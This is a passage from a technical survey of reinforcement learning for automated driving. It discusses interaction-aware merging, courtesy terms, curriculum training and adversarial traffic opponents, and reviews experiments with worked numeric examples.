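The planner by Sadigh and colleagues merges in front of a human driver and relies on the driver braking, whereas a planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind. It also blocks two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and backs up slightly at a junction to get the other driver to go first. The optimisation produced all of these behaviours. A later summary in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer.

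A car trained by reinforcement learning among scripted cars that react to it ends up in much the same position. It has no explicit model of the other drivers, but it learns by trial and error how they respond to its moves, and it chooses moves that lead them to respond in ways that increase its reward.

The approach depends on the other driver noticing. In the merging game, suppose that edging forward loses the learning car 1 point for the time it takes but raises the share of drivers who yield from 80 to 98 per cent. Edging forward and then going earns 6.8, compared with 4.6 for waiting. If one driver in ten is distracted and never yields, the share who yield falls to 88.2 per cent and the same move earns about −4. A car that relies on other drivers' reactions therefore also has to judge whether those drivers are paying attention.

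Scarì and colleagues tested an adapted version of the 2016 controller on 20 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. They took part in pairs, each driving on either the main road or the slip road. In half of the trials, the other car was automated, although the researchers had told participants they would meet only each other. The cars' colours let participants report differences afterwards.

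In 200 trials per condition, participants on the main road collided five times with the automated car and twice with a car driven by another person. Participants on the slip road collided six times with the automated car and once with a car driven by another person. The researchers found no statistically significant difference, but with so few collisions the test could easily have missed a real one.

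The participants' experience differed more clearly. They spent longer looking at the automated car and felt safe less often after the merge. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours drove differently, and one called the automated cars "aggressive, reckless". Another said the car seemed unsure whether to accelerate or stop, so some of the discomfort came from hesitation.

Of those 13, five said they responded by taking the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, and seven became more cautious. A planner that predicts a single best response would be wrong about at least one of these groups.

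The experiment is a limited test of the controller because the researchers had to retune its reward for the new setting, the simulated cars had no mirrors, and most participants were students or researchers at one university.

### Making the car pay for the trouble it causes

A car that can identify polite drivers can also take advantage of them, so better inference alone could leave those drivers worse off. In the simulations in *Bayesian Persuasive Driving* (2018), another driver wants to merge in front of the automated car. The automated car accelerates and ignores the request if that driver seems "nice", but slows down and yields if the driver seems "tough".

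One remedy is a penalty for making the car behind brake, which Lin and colleagues included in the reward for their SUMO merging task. The size of the penalty is delicate. Suppose the designer of the merging game deducts w points each time the other driver brakes to let the learning car in. Going is then better than waiting when

p > 103 / (108 − w)

After seeing the other driver slow, the learning car has a belief of 0.973 that the driver will yield. With no penalty, the threshold for going is 0.954, and with w = 2 it is 0.972, so the car goes in both cases. With w = 3 the threshold is 0.981, and the car always waits. From w = 5 upwards, the car would never go, even if it were certain that the driver would yield.

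A braking penalty also treats all braking alike, including braking that would have happened anyway. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, compare the other driver's situation with an alternative. Their planner minimises

own cost + λ × max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in the alternative)

where λ sets the weight of courtesy. If a lorry is already holding the other driver up, the automated car pays only for the additional delay it causes. The maximum with zero means that it earns nothing for making the driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues base this on evidence that people mind losses more than they value gains.

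The result depends on the alternative, and Sun and colleagues try three: the automated car is absent, does everything it can to help the other driver, or carries on as before. In one scene, a person wants to turn right into the path of an automated car that is going straight on. If the alternative is carrying on, the person would have had to wait anyway, so the automated car leaves them no worse off by going first. Under either of the other two alternatives, it slows down and lets the person turn.

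In simulated lane changes, raising λ, the weight on courtesy, made the automated car leave a larger gap in front of the other driver, who then braked less. When the other driver was slightly faster, a courteous car merged behind instead. In another scene, the automated car reversed to stop a third car from getting in the other driver's way. The courtesy term covered only that driver, so the automated car treated the third car just as an obstacle.

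Real drivers seem to show some courtesy too. Sun and colleagues fitted cost functions with and without the courtesy term to 100 lane changes recorded on a Californian motorway, then used them to predict 53 others. The version with courtesy predicted paths closer to the human ones and left more room for the car behind. The 53 lane changes were not used in the fitting, so the extra parameter alone does not explain the better match.

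Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, build consideration for others into the training of many cars at once. Their method, CoPO, gives each car the reward

cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × average reward of the cars nearby

which is social value orientation applied to a neighbourhood. The angle φ varies between cars according to a bell curve. After each update of the policy, CoPO estimates how a change in the curve's centre or width would have affected the average reward of all the cars, and adjusts both accordingly. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose how considerate the cars should be.

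The researchers tested CoPO in five crowded scenes, starting with 10 to 40 cars, and repeated each experiment eight times. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destinations.

| Scene | Own reward only | Neighbours' reward only | CoPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 70.8 | 65.7 | 73.7 |
| Intersection | 60.5 | 66.8 | 79.0 |
| Tollgate | 82.9 | 57.3 | 86.1 |
| Bottleneck | 72.4 | 71.6 | 79.7 |
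| Parking lot | 61.1 | 6.3 | 65.0 |

At the intersection, selfish cars rushed into the middle and jammed it, while the CoPO cars learned to yield and queue. CoPO's improvement there is far larger than the variation between training runs, but at the roundabout it is smaller than that variation.

Rewards based entirely or mostly on other cars' results worked badly. In the parking lot, a car rewarded only for its neighbours' progress had little reason to park. When Peng and colleagues rewarded every car for the average result of all the cars, none reached its destination in any scene. They explain that one car's actions have too little visible effect on that average for the car to learn from them.

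CoPO needs the neighbours' rewards only during training, so a trained policy could in principle drive among people, whose rewards can't be observed. But the neighbours it trained with were all learning to be considerate too. Peng and colleagues also tested CoPO with some of the cars replaced by ones that followed a simple rule, and found that its cars coped better than selfishly trained ones.

### People and automated cars on real roads

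Courtesy could make an automated car easy to exploit. A person with the same payoffs as the learning car in the merging game should push in once they are more than 95.4 per cent sure that the other car will yield. Few human drivers are that predictable, but a recognisable automated car that nearly always gives way might be.

There is some evidence that people behave differently around automated cars. Scarì and colleagues summarise several field and simulator experiments in which drivers followed automated cars more closely, accepted shorter gaps or felt more comfortable near them. This was often because drivers assumed the cars were predictable or trusted their abilities, so a shorter gap does not prove that a driver is exploiting the car. Shorter gaps still matter for training, because a car that learned among drivers who leave normal gaps would then meet people who leave smaller ones.

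A driving agent that is too ready to pass other vehicles also causes problems. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan reports that California banned Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways in November 2026 after a string of incidents. In one, a robotaxi tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock, in which police cars deliberately hold back the traffic behind them. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its cars for a software update, citing problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where someone directs traffic by hand.

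The incident shows why a car needs to work out the reason for an obstruction. Judged by movement alone, a rolling roadblock looks like a few slow drivers side by side. A car may reasonably look for a way past slow drivers, but it has to stay behind the police. The incident doesn't show how Waymo trained its software.

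## Raising the difficulty of traffic step by step

A car can learn to read other drivers only if doing so sometimes changes its reward. A beginner therefore learns little in traffic so hostile that it crashes almost whatever it does, or so easy that it succeeds almost whatever it does. Curriculum training, which MADRaS was designed for, can avoid both problems by making the traffic harder as the car improves.

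### Why the order might matter

PPO reinforces actions that turn out better than expected. If every action in a situation ends in the same crash, PPO has no better action to reinforce. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *From Attacks to Curricula* about hostile traffic in which the car cannot avoid a crash. They add that training in such traffic can make a policy too cautious.

Bouton and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained their merging car directly in dense traffic. It learned to stand still on the slip road. Under their reward, trying to merge was worthwhile only if success was more likely than a crash, and early in training it probably wasn't. Training first with 5 to 12 other cars, instead of 10 to 14, solved the problem. Rewarding forward movement might have worked too, but the researchers expected it to need more tuning.

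*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* chooses training scenes using learnability, a measure of how much the policy can learn from a scene. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's current success rate in the scene. It is highest, at 0.25, when the policy succeeds half the time, and only about 0.02 when it succeeds in 2 or 98 per cent of attempts. As the policy improves, harder scenes become the most useful for training.

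A curriculum usually changes the overall mix of traffic as well as its order. A car that does well in dense traffic after a curriculum may do so because it had more practice there. An experimenter could check by training a second car on the same episodes in random order.

### More cars and different roads

The simplest curricula add more cars as training progresses. In *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021), cars that first trained in lighter traffic averaged 22 m/s in the hardest setting, compared with 18 m/s for cars trained there from the start.

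In *Reward-Driven Automated Curriculum Learning for Interaction-Aware Self-Driving at Unsignalized Intersections* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a program chooses the number of cars. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of finding out which of several slot machines pays best. Each possible number of cars is one machine. The program is more likely to pick numbers that have brought high rewards, but keeps a small chance of picking each of the others.

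The reward keeps such a program from staying at the empty junction, where driving is easiest. The bonus for success and the penalty for a collision both include a term that grows with the square of the number of cars, so dense traffic lowers a beginner's reward and raises a competent driver's. The program chooses when to move on, but it follows a formula that the designers wrote.

*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) describes a curriculum that adds denser traffic and more lane changes at the end of training. Over the course of training, it also phases out the reward for progress and raises the penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

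Other curricula change the road layout too. Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, trained a car at CARLA junctions without traffic lights. Their program stores up to 1,000 promising scenes and makes small edits to them, such as adding a vehicle or changing its speed. It keeps an edited scene if the policy seems to have enough left to learn from it. The researchers tested the car at junctions it had not seen before:

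| Training scenes | Success, half density (%) | Collisions, half density (%) | Success, full density (%) | Collisions, full density (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 45 | 53 | 16 | 83 |
| Random | 71 | 29 | 35 | 65 |
| Curriculum | 80 | 20 | 56 | 44 |

The curriculum helped most in crowded scenes. By the end of training, however, it was producing more crowded scenes than random sampling did, so extra practice may explain part of the gain. Abouelazm and colleagues did not test this by training on the same scenes in random order.

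A curriculum can choose which scenes to use next from a large collection of recorded ones. With 1,000 training scenes, the best selection methods in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* reached a 99 per cent success rate a billion steps earlier than random sampling. Favouring the scenes with the most vehicles worked as well as the automatic methods when there were 80,000 scenes, but not when there were 1,000.

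The researchers also tried favouring scenes in which the policy drove least like the recorded humans. This sped up learning but could not make the driving realistic, because the reward covered only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. Similarly, a curriculum over obstructive traffic can give a car more practice with drivers who block it, but the reward still determines whether pushing past them leads to a higher return.

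### Early curricula over behaviour

Traffic is harder to order by behaviour than by number of cars, because cooperative traffic is not always the best place to start. In *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019), training began with 20,000 episodes in a "Robot World", where scripted cars on the main road never yielded to a merging car, followed by 50,000 episodes in an "Intelligent World" meant to teach interaction. Drivers who never yield are uncooperative but predictable, so an agent can learn the rules of priority before it meets drivers who may or may not yield.

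In their 2020 paper on levels of reasoning, Bouton and colleagues trained each new driving policy in traffic controlled by earlier policies. The learning car has to change lanes to get past a stopped vehicle. Level 0 is a set of hand-written rules. The level 1 policy learns to merge among level 0 drivers, and the level 2 policy learns to keep its lane among drivers of levels 0 and 1. Training continues this way up to level 5, with odd levels merging and even levels keeping their lane.

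All three merging policies succeeded in more than 90 per cent of tests, but each collided in more than 2 per cent. The level 3 and level 5 policies did better than the level 1 policy among the more advanced drivers, including kinds that the level 3 policy had not trained with. The level 5 policy was barely better than the level 3 policy. The variety of drivers in training may not be the only reason for the improvement over level 1, because the level 3 policy started from the level 1 policy's network and so had more practice at merging.

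### MATS-Gym and regret

*Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Driving* (Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues, 2024) introduced MATS-Gym, a training framework for CARLA that can choose traffic scenes automatically. In the paper's experiment, a short script describes a junction, and a generator sets the learning car's route, the number of other vehicles, their target speed, and whether they keep a safe distance and obey traffic lights. The curriculum therefore varies how the other vehicles behave as well as how many there are.

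The program favours scenes with high regret. If V^π is the average return of policy π in a scene, then

regret(π) = max_π′ V^π′ − V^π

which is how much more the best possible policy π′ would earn there. In the merging game described earlier, a car that always waits has a regret of 5 with a driver who always yields, because it earns 5 and could have earned 10. With a driver who always blocks, its regret is 0, since waiting is the best it can do. A car that always goes has a regret of 0 with the yielding driver and 103 with the blocking one. Choosing scenes by regret therefore gives each car practice with the drivers it handles badly. It also avoids hopeless scenes, because if even the best policy would crash, there is nothing to regret.

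Nobody knows the best possible return, so MATS-Gym uses the highest return achieved in that scene so far. The estimated regret is therefore too low if the car has never found the solution to a difficult scene, and too high if the car was once lucky. For example, when half of all drivers yield, waiting earns 4 on average and is the best policy. But a car that once went and met a yielding driver has a highest return of 10. Its estimated regret for waiting is then 6, so the program may keep returning to a scene in which the car has nothing left to learn.

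Brunnbauer and colleagues trained policies for 150,000 steps. Early in training, the generator shifted towards scenes with straight crossings, fewer vehicles and drivers who kept a safe distance. On 12 scenes kept for testing, policies trained with the curriculum and with random sampling at first performed comparably, but the curriculum-trained policies later lost less of their performance. This is modest evidence, based on three training runs per method. The drivers' behaviour, the number of vehicles and the routes changed together, so their separate effects are unknown. The reward depended only on progress and speed, and the researchers did not compare collision rates in this experiment.

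### A teacher that drives the traffic

*Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from Abouelazm's group, isolates the effect of traffic behaviour more clearly, because every episode starts with eight traffic cars and the way they drive is varied. One neural network, the teacher, controls all of them and receives the full state of the scene. The learning car, or student, has only a camera, a laser scanner and measurements of its own motion. Both learn by PPO.

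A difficulty setting λ tells the teacher what kind of traffic to produce. It runs in steps of 0.25 from 1 (helpful) through 0 (self-interested) to −1 (hostile). Each traffic car's reward has two parts:

reward = own part + student part

own part = (1 − K) × max(ε, 1 − |λ|) × traffic car's own driving reward

student part = K × λ × student's driving reward

K = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance to the student in metres, σ is 5 and ε is 0.1. The traffic car's own driving reward covers progress, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and comfort. The constant ε keeps some weight on the driving reward even when λ is 1 or −1. If λ is within 0.1 of zero, the student part uses 0.1 with the sign of λ in place of λ.

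Suppose a traffic car is 5 m from the student, λ is −0.5 and the traffic car's own driving reward is 1. K is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The traffic car's own driving contributes 0.39 × 0.5 × 1, or about 0.20, to its total reward. If the student's reward is also 1, the student's driving contributes 0.61 × (−0.5) × 1, or about −0.30, and the total is −0.11. If the student's reward is −1, that contribution becomes +0.30 and the total is 0.50, so the traffic car gains when the student does badly.

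The effect of λ depends heavily on distance. On the social value orientation scale, −45° gives equal weight to one's own gain and the other driver's loss. At λ = −0.5, a traffic car is hostile at 5 m (about −57°) but nearly egoistic at 10 m (−9°).

Even at λ = 0, where the traffic cars should simply be selfish, the factor 1 − K in the formula reduces the weight of a car's own driving reward as it approaches the student, to 27 per cent at 4 m. The traffic car is therefore penalised much less for a crash with the student than for a crash elsewhere, and it may drive more recklessly near the student than a selfish driver would.

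Training alternates between the teacher and the student:

1. The teacher trains for 10 iterations while the student's policy stays fixed. The program draws λ at random so that the teacher practises every level.
2. In an optional recalibration step, the student drives 100 test episodes across the levels, and the results determine where its next round of training starts.
3. The student trains for 10 iterations while the teacher's policy stays fixed. If the student succeeded in more than 75 per cent of episodes in the last iteration, the traffic becomes harder. If it succeeded in fewer than 25 per cent, the traffic becomes easier. Otherwise λ stays the same.

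The student also has a 30 per cent chance of returning to an easier level, so that it doesn't forget what it has learned. The teacher and student train in alternating phases, so neither network has to adapt to changes in the other during a phase, although the traffic changes each time the teacher trains again.

### Did the traffic get harder?

These are the results for the student trained with recalibration:

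| λ | Student's success (%) | Student's reward | Speed of traffic cars (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 45 | −1.13 | 1.71 |
| −0.5 | 39 | −2.46 | 2.39 |
| −1 | 40 | −2.41 | 2.39 |

Traffic became harder as λ fell from 1 to −0.5, but its difficulty hardly changed below that. This may be because at −0.5, a nearby traffic car already has more to gain from the student's failure than from its own good driving. Without recalibration, the student's success rate rose from 40 per cent at λ = 0 to 45 per cent at λ = −1, although its reward fell.

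The scale also changes how many cars are moving. In Abouelazm and colleagues' example scenes, only the car directly ahead of the student moves at λ = 1, to clear the path. At λ = 0 half of the cars enter the junction, and at λ = −1 all of them enter at once. A curriculum that varies the cars' behaviour can therefore also vary the amount of moving traffic.

The paper doesn't report how much training took place at each value of λ, so it is unclear how far the student progressed through the levels. The student's final success rate was 65 per cent even in the easiest traffic, below the 75 per cent needed to move on. However, it may have done better at the junctions it trained on, and recalibration could also have started it at a harder level.

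### The student that waited

Abouelazm and colleagues compared the curriculum student with one trained only among CARLA's rule-based cars. The junctions in these tests were new to both students.

| Traffic | Student | Success (%) | Collision (%) | Timeout (%) | Speed (m/s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Curriculum | 72 | 21 | 0 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| Rule-based | Rule-trained | 76 | 3 | 18 | 1.35 | 0.59 |
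| Helpful (λ = 1) | Curriculum | 65 | 31 | 4 | 1.81 | 0.43 |
| Helpful (λ = 1) | Rule-trained | 43 | 38 | 18 | 0.81 | −0.15 |
| Selfish (λ = 0) | Curriculum | 45 | 53 | 0 | 1.73 | −1.13 |
| Selfish (λ = 0) | Rule-trained | 47 | 53 | 0 | 0.86 | −1.72 |
| Hostile (λ = −1) | Curriculum | 40 | 58 | 0 | 1.63 | −2.41 |
| Hostile (λ = −1) | Rule-trained | 41 | 59 | 0 | 0.82 | −2.62 |

In rule-based traffic, the curriculum student collided seven times as often as the rule-trained student and earned less reward, which contradicts the paper's claim that the curriculum led to "safer navigation in rule-based traffic". In hostile traffic, the two collided about equally often. The curriculum student's clearest advantage was speed, and it also covered more of its route in the teacher's traffic.

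The rule-trained student had learned to wait until the other cars had cleared the junction. Abouelazm and colleagues call this policy exploitative and unrealistic, but it is a reasonable response to the training traffic. The other cars leave the simulation once they reach their destinations, so a car that waits long enough will often find the junction empty. On a busy real road, more cars would keep arriving. A steady stream of rule-based traffic might therefore have discouraged waiting, even if the other drivers behaved the same way.

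Waiting worked less well in the teacher's traffic. At λ = 1, most of the other cars stand still to help the student, so a student that waits for them to leave may run out of time. At λ = 0 and −1, driving slowly did not protect the rule-trained student from collisions.

In rule-based traffic, the curriculum student's collision rate was 18 percentage points higher and its timeout rate 18 points lower. It also succeeded slightly less often and left the road in 7 per cent of episodes, compared with 3. Judged by these outcomes, it drove better only if running out of time is worse than crashing. Its higher speed is a real benefit, but few passengers would accept that many more crashes in exchange.

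The case for the curriculum is stronger in hostile traffic, where the curriculum-trained student drove twice as fast as the rule-trained student with no more collisions. But it still covered only 45 per cent of its route on average, compared with 40 per cent for the rule-trained student. It was also the only one of the two that had trained in the teacher's traffic.

The curriculum may produce better driving, or only a different balance between speed and safety. An experimenter could test this by training several students in rule-based traffic with different penalties for crashes and delay, since the merging game showed that changing the crash penalty can be enough to make a waiting car go. If none of these students matched the curriculum student's speed at the same collision rate, the curriculum would have improved the driving in a way that changing the reward could not.

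### Harder traffic, chosen more carefully

Several curricula from 2026 leave out helpful drivers and add hostile traffic to ordinary traffic. *PCASim* (2026), for example, describes a PPO driver trained on scenes that range from benign to highly adversarial. Training against adversaries designed only to make the learning car fail creates further problems, but a curriculum can at least control which of their attacks the car meets.

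Mei and colleagues tried to remove attacks that no driver could avoid. They altered the path of a vehicle in recorded traffic to endanger the learning car, then let a rule-based expert drive the same scene. They counted the scene as solvable if the expert avoided a collision and covered at least 85 per cent of the route. Training the generator of the altered paths to prefer solvable scenes cut the share of unsolvable ones from about 4 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The altered vehicles came as close to hitting the learning car as before.

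They then compared ways of choosing among the solvable scenes:

| Training scenes | Crashes, normal traffic (%) | Route covered, normal traffic (%) | Crashes, hostile traffic (%) | Route covered, hostile traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7 | 73.7 | 40.3 | 65.8 |
| Hostile, unfiltered, random choice | 16.0 | 75.7 | 35.8 | 67.7 |
| Solvable, random choice | 14.8 | 77.8 | 33.3 | 70.1 |
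| Solvable, by fixed difficulty score | 14.7 | 74.5 | 35.5 | 66.2 |
| Solvable, by past results | 14.9 | 77.1 | 35.0 | 69.2 |
| Solvable, by predicted success | 11.8 | 79.3 | 31.4 | 71.7 |

The best policy crashed less and got further in both kinds of traffic. The comparison suggests that having a curriculum matters less than how it measures difficulty. Choosing scenes by a fixed difficulty score or by past results was no better overall than choosing at random. Only choosing them by predicting how the current policy would do in each scene improved results. But results typically varied by one to four points between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

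The successful method gives each scene a weight of 1 − p, where p is the predicted chance of success. It gives the most weight to scenes the car is certain to fail, whereas learnability, p(1 − p), gives them none. This makes sense only if the impossible scenes have already been removed. The filter does this imperfectly, because the expert knows in advance how the other vehicles will move. A scene the expert can solve may still be impossible for a car that has to react to what it sees.

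Training in more hostile traffic can also make a policy more cautious. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), corrective training on adversarial scenes reduced a policy's failures by 30 to 37.5 per cent in scenes kept for testing. The policy's average acceleration in those scenes also fell sharply, which the researchers interpret as more conservative driving in unfamiliar situations. But in one setting, it accelerated harder in the scenes used for tuning to escape known threats.

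Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CoopDistill*, looked for situations in which too much caution is the problem, such as blocked paths and chains of yielding that leave a whole group of cars waiting. Their curriculum first runs a conventional planner, then gives extra practice on scenes in which the planner fails or causes long delays, mixed with fresh scenes. Compared with the planner, the complete system raised success rates by 2.1 to 27.1 percentage points and reduced delays by 7.3 to 27.3 per cent, with no collisions in the tests. The curriculum accounts for only part of this result, because the cars can also exchange information and coordinate their movements, and they fall back on the planner whenever a learned manoeuvre looks unsafe or unhelpful.

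## Traffic trained to make the learner fail

A curriculum controls how much hostile traffic a car meets, but the hostile behaviour still has to be scripted or learned. If a designer scripts it, the learning car may learn to beat only that script. Adversarial training replaces the script with an opponent that also learns and is rewarded when the learning car does badly. Once the learning car can handle one attack, the opponent is rewarded for finding another.

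### Training for the worst case

Behaviour randomisation looks for the policy with the highest average return across many kinds of traffic. Adversarial training looks for the policy that does best in the traffic that suits it least:

max_π min_{σ∈Σ} J(π, σ)

As before, π is the learning car's policy, σ is the traffic cars' behaviour and J is the learning car's average return. Σ is the set of behaviours the designer allows. The minimum over σ gives the worst traffic for each policy, and the maximum over π gives the policy whose worst result is highest.

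Solving this exactly is impractical for neural networks, so Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, train the two sides in turn:

1. Both sides start with random policies.
2. The opponent's policy stays fixed while the learner trains for a set number of iterations.
3. The learner's policy stays fixed while the opponent trains. The opponent's reward is the learner's reward with the sign reversed.
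4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the policies settle.

In one study, the opponent pushes on the bodies of simulated robots, for example on the feet of a walking robot, instead of driving a car. On four tasks, with 50 training runs each, robots trained against this opponent received more reward on average than ordinarily trained ones, even when nothing was pushing them. Adversarial training therefore doesn't have to make a policy worse in ordinary conditions.

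Suppose the traffic in the merging game at first always yields. The learning car learns to go, which earns 10. The traffic then learns to block, which turns the 10 into −100, so the learning car learns to wait. The traffic keeps blocking, because a waiting car earns 3 when blocked and 5 when let in. Neither side can now do better by changing only its own policy. Always waiting guarantees the learning car at least 3 per merge, and no other policy guarantees as much. A car that went once in a hundred merges would average about 2 against traffic that always blocks.

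That guarantee lowers the car's score only when nearly all drivers yield. By waiting, the car loses 3.92 points per merge if 99 per cent of drivers yield, but nothing if fewer than 95.4 per cent do.

In some games, the players never settle on fixed strategies. Suppose the learning car must pass a traffic car on the left or the right, and the traffic car can block one side. If the learning car always goes left, the traffic car learns to block the left. The learning car then switches to the right, the traffic car follows, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites later work that found the method of Pinto and colleagues unstable even on simple linear problems, as well as criticism that the method does not treat risk explicitly and so cannot avoid catastrophic events.

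### Opponents in other cars and opponents in the sensors

Papers on adversarial driving use the same terms for two kinds of opponent. One kind drives one or more of the traffic cars. The other falsifies what the learning car observes in ordinary traffic, for instance by making the car ahead seem further away. Training against false observations may protect a car from faulty or hacked sensors, but teaches it little about obstructive drivers.

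Two recent methods described as adversarial falsify the driving agent's observations. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, report a success rate at least 27.9 per cent higher than earlier methods. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, limit the number of attacks per episode because dangerous moments are rare in real driving. Their car had a collision rate of 3.67 per cent at the default traffic density. Against continuous attacks, which it had not faced in training, it matched the success rate of the best earlier methods and had 27 per cent fewer collisions.

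Both groups reward the opponent only for crashes. They argue that an opponent rewarded for reducing the learning car's total reward may learn only to slow the car or make its ride uncomfortable. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), in which the opponent does drive a traffic car, argues instead for rewarding the opponent for any loss of the learning car's reward. Its method, ADV-0, does this so that the opponent also finds ways to make the learning car stall at a junction or leave its route.

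ADV-0's choice is more useful for research on obstruction. In the merging game, an opponent rewarded only for crashes gains nothing by blocking a car that waits, since no crash occurs either way, but one rewarded for reducing the learner's reward still blocks, which takes 2 points from the waiting car.

### Why the opponent needs limits

An unrestricted opponent can simply ram the learning car. In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019), two such opponents made the tested car fail in all 1,000 episodes, and each opponent also failed in about 98 per cent of them. A car can sometimes evade a lone attacker. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, a rule-based attack hit a car replaying a recorded drive every time, but it hit a car driven by a trained policy, which could dodge,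 in only 66 per cent of scenes.

Crashes that no driver could avoid distort training by rewarding habits that don't make the learning car safer. Suppose every policy ends in a crash with a penalty of 100, and only the timing varies. With a discount factor of 0.99, the crash lowers the return by 90 if it comes after 10 steps and by 55 if it comes after 60, so the car gets a higher return by hanging back to delay it. If the reward also increases with distance, the car may get a higher return by covering as much ground as it can before the impact.

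Designers therefore restrict Σ, but they can also restrict it too much. *SaFeR* (2026) points out that an overcautious limit produces scenes that are possible to survive but too easy to be useful. The main limits rule out different things:

| Limit | What it rules out | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent has its own driving reward | Attacks that also harm the opponent | Unavoidable crashes that spare the opponent |
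| Realism | Paths that people would hardly ever drive | Lifelike crashes that nobody could avoid |
| Solvability | Crashes that nobody could avoid | Strange but avoidable attacks |
| Blame | Crashes that are not the learning car's fault | Attacks that provoke a mistake |
| Mixing with ordinary traffic | Nothing, but attacks become rarer | Any attack |

### Opponents with journeys of their own

Wachi rewarded each opponent for its own speed and for staying near the centre of the road, and added a bonus when the tested car crashed or arrived very late. An opponent that rams the tested car loses part of its own reward. The λ teacher described earlier has a similar limit, since its traffic cars always give some weight to their own driving.

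With several opponents, the designer has to decide which of them earned the bonus. Suppose one car brakes in front of the tested car while another fills the next lane, and neither would cause a crash alone. Wachi's program checks for this by running the episode again with one opponent at a time, then with pairs. If the tested car fails with a single opponent, that opponent gets the most credit. If it fails only with a particular pair, both members share the credit. The program then spreads each opponent's bonus over the episode, giving more to actions taken close to the tested car. Heavy traffic requires many reruns, because ten opponents form 45 pairs.

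Wachi also made the opponents train on a fixed proportion of episodes in which the tested car had failed, since such episodes are rare at first. The table shows failure rates on a simulated two-lane coast road:

| Opponents' training | Tested car, one opponent (%) | That opponent (%) | Tested car, two opponents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own driving reward only | 3.4 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Bonus for failures only | 98.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
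| Both rewards | 5.4 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Both, with the bonus spread by closeness | 42.3 | 1.8 | 56.7 |
| The same, with reruns | 65.6 | 2.0 | 69.2 |
| The same, with extra practice on failures | 78.1 | 2.8 | 84.5 |

The trained opponents made the tested car fail in most episodes and rarely failed themselves. In one episode, an opponent made the tested car hit a rock without any contact between the two cars. The contribution of the reruns is less certain. They appear to help even with one opponent, when there is no credit to divide, so luck in training may explain part of that improvement.

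The experiment shows that opponents can learn to obstruct without ramming. Because the tested car followed fixed rules, the experiment can't show what a learning car would learn from such opponents or how it would then drive in ordinary traffic.

### Attacks that a person might make

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, short for closed-loop adversarial training, keep the opponent close to human driving. They start from nine-second scenes recorded on real roads. The first second stays as recorded. For the other eight, a program trained to predict human driving proposes 32 possible paths for one of the other cars, and CAT gives each a score:

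score = probability that a person would drive the path × chance that it hits the learning car

CAT estimates the chance of a collision from the learning car's last five runs through the scene. Suppose a path with a probability of 0.3 would have hit the car in one of those runs, a path with a probability of 0.1 in four, and a path with a probability of 0.01 in all five. If the runs count equally, multiplying each path's probability by its share of hits gives scores of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.01. CAT picks the second path over the third, which would have hit the car in every run, because drivers are very unlikely to take the third.

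The opponent then follows its path to the end, whatever the learning car does. By the definitions used here, it is adversarial when CAT chooses the path and unresponsive while driving it. The learning car can often escape by driving differently than it did in its recent runs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues trained cars on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others:

| Training traffic | Route covered, recorded traffic (%) | Crashes, recorded traffic (%) | Route covered, CAT attacks (%) | Crashes, CAT attacks (%) |
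|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 72.9 | 19.9 | 63.5 | 43.3 |
| Rule-based attacks | 62.4 | 15.6 | 56.7 | 30.3 |
| Attacks prepared before training | 68.9 | 17.2 | 63.5 | 37.0 |
| CAT | 72.5 | 13.4 | 67.6 | 28.2 |

In recorded traffic, the CAT-trained car covered about as much of its route as a car trained without attacks, and it crashed less. Training with rule-based attacks also reduced crashes, but the car covered about ten percentage points less of its route, which the researchers attribute to excessive caution. CAT also generated the attacks in the hostile test, so the CAT-trained car had already trained against attacks of that kind.

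ADV-0 builds on the same idea. If J is the return that the learning car would earn against a given path, the ideal opponent chooses that path with a probability proportional to

probability that a person would drive it × exp(−J/τ)

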